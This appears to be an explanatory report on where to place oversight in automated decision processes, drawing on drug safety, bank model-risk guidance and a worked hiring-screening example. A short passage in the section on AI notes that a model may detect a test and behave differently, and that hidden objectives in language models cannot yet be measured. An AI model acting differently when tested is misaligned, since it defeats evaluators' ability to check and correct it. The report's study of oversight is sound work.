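A validated process can still fail if its raw material is bad. In 2008 the FDA linked contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, to dozens of deaths. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently substituted a cheaper chemical that was similar enough to heparin to pass the standard tests. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese factory that supplied the active ingredient, because it had confused the factory with one that had a similar name. The remedy included new tests of the material itself that could detect the chemical, as well as better oversight of suppliers.

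### Checking a bank's models before use

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and detect fraud. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of using such models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, applied to all banks it supervised, in proportion to their size and their use of models.

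SR 11-7 covered a model's development, validation and use. Developers were to test a model and document its purpose, theory and data. People who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval were then to examine it, normally before the bank relied on it. The bank was to keep an inventory of its models, monitor their results, and review each one at least once a year. It was also to validate models it bought from vendors.

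Validation had to cover a model's design as well as its accuracy. For example, a reviewer of the care management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have asked whether medical spending was the right thing to predict.

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps most of the same structure, and independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed should still provide "effective challenge" from development to monitoring. But it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and each bank can decide how often to validate a model. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

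A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. The guidance still covers other AI models. If a large bank uses a conventional statistical score to filter loan applications and a language model to summarise each file for the loan officer, the guidance applies to the score but not to the summary, even if the officer reads only the summary.

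One reasonable argument for the exclusion is that validation methods designed for a credit score may not suit a model that can produce a different answer each time and that its vendor updates often. But the exclusion also leaves the systems that banks understand least without the most detailed guidance on early checks. The OCC's notice to banks about the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

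Without waiting for new guidance, regulators had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions and risk tiers for such inspections (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

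On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI, including ordinary systems. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure and how much authority the bank has given it, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2, by contrast, excludes simple rule-based software.

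The framework also brings back some early checks. A bank may, for example, document before deployment what an agent is allowed to do, which data it can use and when a human must review its actions, then assess the agent again after a major change. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to the law firm summary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It describes what examiners might ask, and a bank that has done none of this work has not broken a rule.

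### What carries over to AI

The sampling problem takes a different form in AI. Testing a model doesn't destroy it, and a developer can run thousands of tests cheaply, so a fault that appears in 1% of ordinary requests is easy to find. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, yet it would happen about ten times a day in a service that handles 10 million requests daily. A model may also detect a test and behave differently, and more tests of the same kind would not solve that problem.

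Food and drug companies can validate a process because they repeat it. Hiring and lending are similar, since an employer may put 10,000 applications through the same filter. Asking whether a later step will correct a hazard is useful here too. If a lender's filter declines a good applicant, no later step corrects the error, so the filter itself needs a control.

Training a frontier model is much less repetitive than making a drug. A drug company can make several batches to show that its process is consistent, but an AI developer is unlikely to repeat an expensive training run just to check for the same result. The next model will probably use different data, rewards and methods. Validation can still help with recurring parts of the process, such as the programs that grade a model's work during reinforcement learning.

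Control points also require a known hazard and a way to measure it. Food scientists know which temperatures kill *Salmonella*, and a thermometer can measure them. An employer can measure the gap in selection rates between groups, though it has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Nobody has a comparable way to measure a hidden objective in a language model. Developers also keep discovering new hazards. Before the experiments on subliminal learning, a developer would have had little reason to list strings of numbers as a hazard.

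Inspectors in the older industries can see the process directly. Slaughterhouses cannot legally operate without government inspection, FDA inspectors can enter drug factories, and bank examiners can demand internal records. Frontier AI developers generally face no such inspections in the United States, although the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside them. The heparin case shows that a right of entry helps little if inspectors don't know which site to visit. New York's register of large AI developers will leave a similar gap for internal models.

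## How can oversight be placed where it changes outcomes?

Employers repeat the same hiring steps thousands of times, so they can look for the steps that most need a check, much as food plants choose their critical control points. Suppose a city home-care service that is always short of staff receives 10,000 applications a year. If an experienced recruiter read every application in full, 2,000 applicants would get an interview. The service interviews only 1,080 of those 2,000.

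### Listing the errors and the steps

The service first has to decide which errors matter and how much. Missing a good applicant leaves shifts uncovered, which the service counts as a loss of five hours of staff time. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes one hour. These figures reflect the employer's interests but not the applicants'.

The service then lists every step that affects who gets an interview, including settings that nobody regards as decisions.

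| Step | What happens | Good applicants left |
|---|---|---|
| Licence question | The system rejects anyone without a driving licence | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Default | The system closes an application if the applicant doesn't finish an online test within a week | 1,650 |
| Score | Software rejects anyone who scores below 60 out of 100 | 1,200 |
| Routing | Scores of 60 to 75 go to a shared queue, higher scores to a local recruiter | 1,200 |
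| Summary and review | A recruiter reads an AI summary and decides whom to interview | 1,080 |

Routing doesn't remove any applicants, but recruiters may spend less time on each application in a crowded queue. The service should also record who chose each setting. Perhaps a manager wrote the licence question years ago, a technician picked the one-week limit and the vendor suggested the pass mark. The service doesn't yet know the figures in the last column, because nobody has read the rejected applications.

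### Replaying past applications

To estimate how much each step affects the outcome, the service can rerun last year's applications with one step changed. This is easy if the software always gives the same application the same score. Bommasani and colleagues used this property of pymetrics' models. They chose 1,000 applicants at random, and the vendor scored 939 of them with 495 models. All 939 passed at least 52 models, although many applicants had failed every model that scored them in the real hiring process. A rejection therefore depended partly on which models scored the applicant.

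Other steps take more work to replay. A language model may summarise the same application differently each time, so the service would need several summaries of each application. It can measure how the summaries affect recruiters by giving half of the recruiters, chosen at random, the full text instead.

Suppose recruiters take three minutes per application, reject 10% of the good applicants they see and interview 10% of the unsuitable ones. The service might then get these results:

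| Change | More good applicants interviewed | Extra staff hours | Net benefit in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the pass mark from 60 to 50 | 135 | 135 | 540 |
| Require a licence only for jobs that involve driving | 72 | 19 | 341 |
| Remind applicants before closing their applications | 36 | 10 | 170 |
| Show recruiters the full application | 60 | 150 | 150 |

Later steps reduce the benefit of an early change. The new licence rule would let in 120 more good applicants, but 10 of them would not finish the test, the score would remove another 30 and recruiters would reject 8.

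Lowering the pass mark has the largest net benefit in this example, but all four changes are worth making, including the one at the final review. As with the two lenders, the combined benefit won't equal the sum of the separate benefits, so the service should recalculate after each change.

An employer can also use replay to find individual decisions that need another look. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) re-scores each person after changing characteristics such as sex and race to those of the favoured group. If the decision changes, a reviewer should examine it. Reviewing the 5% of decisions this method ranked highest would find 55% of the people whose rejection depended on those characteristics, compared with 6% for a review guided only by group membership.

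Barach tested the method on census and criminal justice records, not on job applications. The 55% also depends on the test's definition of harm, which counts a decision as harmful if it changes under this same procedure. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not bring it within the legal standard, because supposedly neutral qualifications were also related to the protected characteristics.

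### Reading a random sample of rejected applications

Replay shows which applicants would have passed under a different rule, but not whether they would have been good at the job. The service can learn more by having recruiters read a random sample of the 5,000 applications that the score rejects each year.

Lawyers in the United States already use this technique. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and search software may discard most of a collection before a lawyer reads it. In an "elusion test", lawyers review a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute about neck-worn fans in which the plaintiff was ordered to run an elusion test after the two sides fought over missing emails. The Future Society & IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*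 (2023) has a section on checking "exclusionary steps" like these.

The number of applications to read is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is a first guess at the share of good applicants among those rejected, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the service guesses 10% and accepts a margin of three percentage points, it needs to read 385 applications. At ten minutes each, that takes about 64 hours. If 35 of the 385 turn out to be good, the service can be fairly confident that the score rejected between 310 and 600 good applicants that year.

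Comparing two groups requires reading more applications. With 385 from each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4.2 points. Reviewers also need a larger sample when good applicants are rare among the rejected, a problem that ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* describes for legal documents. If only 1% of a very large pile were good, estimating that share with the same relative precision would take about 4,200 applications.

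The reviewers should not know which applications the software rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists this knowledge as a source of bias in legal reviews. The service can avoid this bias by hiding the scores and mixing rejected applications with ones that passed.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns of two other limits in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Reviewers may find an error only after it has caused harm, and people outside the sample get no remedy. The home-care service can reduce the first problem by reviewing the sample before it sends rejections, while it can still interview any good applicants it finds. To help applicants outside the sample, it has to use the results to change the score or the pass mark. The EDPS also recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is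 high or the system is less certain.

Even a full review shows only what recruiters think of an application. To find out whether rejected applicants would do well, the service has to interview and hire some of them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used a large American company's records for jobs such as consulting and data science to study how an algorithm could do this deliberately. A standard algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Their alternative added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it chose the one it had less information about.

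| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rate was five percentage points lower with the bonus than with the standard algorithm, but both did much better than the recruiters. These are estimates from past records, not a live trial. Li and colleagues had to infer outcomes for applicants the company had never interviewed from the outcomes of similar applicants it had interviewed.

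A little randomness can also improve the next version of a screening tool. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that an algorithm trained on human decisions can remove the humans' bias only if those decisions were inconsistent enough. If the home-care service has never interviewed anyone without a licence, its records cannot show that such people do the job well.

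### Keeping the process open to inspection

A change log helps the service find out why its results have changed. Each entry records the old and new settings, who made the change and why, and how both versions handled the same past applications. Suppose the vendor updates its scoring model in March and the share of applicants who pass stays at 37.5%. The comparison on past applications might show that 300 people who passed under the old model fail under the new one, while another 300 who failed now pass. The overall pass rate wouldn't show this, but a recruiter could read some of those 600 applications and judge which version is better.

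The service can also test each component separately. To test the summaries, staff could take 200 applications that mention a care qualification and count how many summaries leave it out. To test the recruiters, staff could add invented applications with a known error to the queue and count how many of the errors the recruiters catch. EDPS describes a similar system at X-ray checkpoints, which shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable times and tells them at once whether they missed one. Separate tests can miss faults that appear only when the components work together, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update, so the service should also test the whole process.

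Some errors happen too fast for anyone to stop, but people can set limits in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking in a car. A person can't veto the braking in time but can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The home-care service might block the software from rejecting applications with missing data, and suspend automatic rejections for a position if one group's pass rate falls below 80% of another's. Someone then has to check how often these limits apply and revise them as needed.

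Outside auditors need the rejected applications as well as the successful ones, along with the pass mark, the instructions for the AI summaries and the change log. With only a table of average scores, they can't rerun any of the screening.

### Giving each check to someone who can act on it

A check is useful only if someone can notice the error and correct it in time. Recruiters at the home-care service can't notice a bad licence question, because the applicants it removes never reach them. They could notice a misleading summary only if they also had the full application.

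The service can divide oversight among named people. In Gaube and colleagues' interview example, recruiters are responsible for individual cases, an analyst for patterns and a compliance officer for discrimination law. Baum and Laux add that someone independent should review the overall pattern if the only person available to oversee decisions is also the one who signs off on them.

People who are in a position to notice problems early also need real authority to act on them. EDPS gives the example of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers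 could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

After adding a check, the service has to watch for people shifting their discretion to steps the check doesn't cover. Suppose an analyst starts reviewing the pass mark, and a manager who wants fewer applications responds by making a care certificate compulsory. The number of people rejected on their score might then fall from 5,000 to 3,000, while another 2,000 are rejected before scoring because they lack the certificate. The audited step would look much better, but 5,000 people would still lose their chance of an interview. Similarly, when OpenAI restricted its Astra models, researchers moved most of the affected computing work to other models.

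The service can detect this by counting how many people leave at every step each month, including the steps it doesn't audit. It should also log each new requirement, new default or change in routing as a separate change to the hiring process.

### Proving that oversight works before adopting an algorithm

The procedure so far applies to software that the service already uses. Green's proposal for "institutional oversight" would require a government agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, by showing two things in a written report.

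The agency would first show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, might be unacceptable however accurate they are. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans decide | Only humans decide |
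| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide |

Where humans mainly decide, Green would allow an algorithm to help only if rigorous research shows a benefit. The home-care service might let software check whether an applicant can work weekends, which is a matter of fact. Judging whether someone would be patient with a confused client takes more discretion, so the service would need strong evidence that a score helps before using one.

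The agency would also have to show that its human oversight works. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then test the people who will use the algorithm. For example, the home-care service could give its recruiters applications with known scoring errors and measure how many they correct. If they correct no more than chance would predict, the service could not cite their review as a safeguard. The agency would also need a plan to monitor overrides after adoption, including whether they differ by race.

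The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. If the algorithm later caused harm, people would debate whether leaders should have adopted it, as well as whether an employee should have caught the mistake.

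None of the human oversight policies Green surveyed required agencies, before deploying an algorithm, to test how people worked with it. California's 2025 privacy rules and the EU's AI Act now include parts of his proposal, but neither requires proof that overseers catch errors.

EDPS (2025) also calls for evidence about human oversight, and highlights a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for organisations to justify their systems, rotate overseers and publish the results of tests of their oversight. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions treat the system as if it made the decisions alone.

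Under Green's proposal, a slow approval process could delay a good algorithm, and an agency could present weak evidence to a council with little technical expertise. The proposal also covers only governments, so a private employer using the same software would not need approval.

### Where to stop looking for earlier causes

Every step has an earlier cause. The home-care service rejects applicants without a driving licence because a manager wrote the question about it, and some applicants have no licence because driving lessons are expensive. If the service always had to move oversight to an earlier cause, it would never settle on where to put it.

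It can use a stopping rule based on leverage, cost and authority. Let B be the net benefit of a feasible change, q the chance that a check would lead to that change, and c the cost of the check. The service should examine an earlier step if

q × B > c

and if someone it can reach has the authority to make the change. Reviewing the licence question might take 20 hours. Since a better question is worth 341 hours, the review is worthwhile if it has more than about a 6% chance of changing the rule. The service has no authority over the price of driving lessons, so it can stop there.

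The vendor's training data are a harder case. Suppose better data would bring the service a net benefit of 100 hours, but an audit would take 200. The service should not do the audit by itself. If 30 cities used the same model and each would benefit equally, the total benefit would be 3,000 hours, and a joint audit could easily be worthwhile. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants for more than one employer. If those employers each apply the rule separately, they can all stop too early, so there is good reason for a regulator or a group of customers to examine the vendor.

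If a step strongly affects outcomes, overseers should look for ways to change it even when they have no authority over it. The service can't retrain the vendor's model, but it can ask for changes in its next contract, choose another product or take its evidence to a regulator.

The rule also works badly when nobody can estimate B in advance. The service can begin with evidence that is easy to collect, such as how many people leave at each step, but it may still miss a fault that nobody has imagined. It should therefore keep checking the final results even if its calculations support checking an earlier step instead. Legal rights also limit the rule. If the licence requirement unlawfully excludes disabled applicants, the service must change it even if the calculation shows no net benefit.

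Steps can also be hard to separate. Kwon and Casper describe internal company AI systems that can call on other AI systems, modify their code and start training runs, and argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. A developer could still restrict what each system may access, but it could not simply rank the steps as the home-care service does.

### Blurred responsibility, secrets and gaming

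Adding checks can leave everyone assuming that someone else will catch the problem. Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 9%. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses 55%, together they miss about 30%, the same as one careful reviewer. EDPS recommends that organisations consider having two people judge a case without seeing each other's decision, which at least prevents one from copying the other. The home-care service should also make one person responsible for each step and one senior manager responsible for the whole process.

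Vendors may object that audits would expose their secrets. One way to deal with this is an agreement like the one between pymetrics and Bommasani and colleagues, which required the researchers to keep proprietary information confidential but did not let pymetrics edit, restrict or veto their work. Some tests need even less access. Barach's method requires only two scores for each decision, so an auditor could check 10,000 decisions with 20,000 queries without seeing the code.

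Confidentiality terms can also keep useful critics away. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's algorithm, but according to EDPS it faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Vendors that share data voluntarily may stop once researchers publish something unwelcome. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage vendors from sharing data. They want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

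Companies can also game an early check. If a vendor knows which past applications the service uses to test updates, it can tune its model to do well on those. The service should choose new test cases regularly and draw its random samples after the software has made its decisions. A vendor might also equalise pass rates by letting through weak applicants from one group, whom recruiters then reject. The pass rates would look fair, but no more people from that group would be hired. The service would notice this only if it also compared interviews and hires across groups.

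### How much evidence supports moving checks earlier

Researchers have rarely compared how people are affected when an organisation puts effort into earlier checks rather than putting the same effort into the final review. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of care management comes close, but its results for the new training label and for the doctors' reviews are based on different data and different measures.

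The newer studies mostly test ways of finding faults. Bommasani and colleagues replayed real hiring models but had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Li and colleagues estimated what a different algorithm would have done. Neither study shows whether hiring improves after an employer assigns someone to oversee the early steps. We also don't know how good a final review could become with better design and training, which Green calls an "open empirical question".
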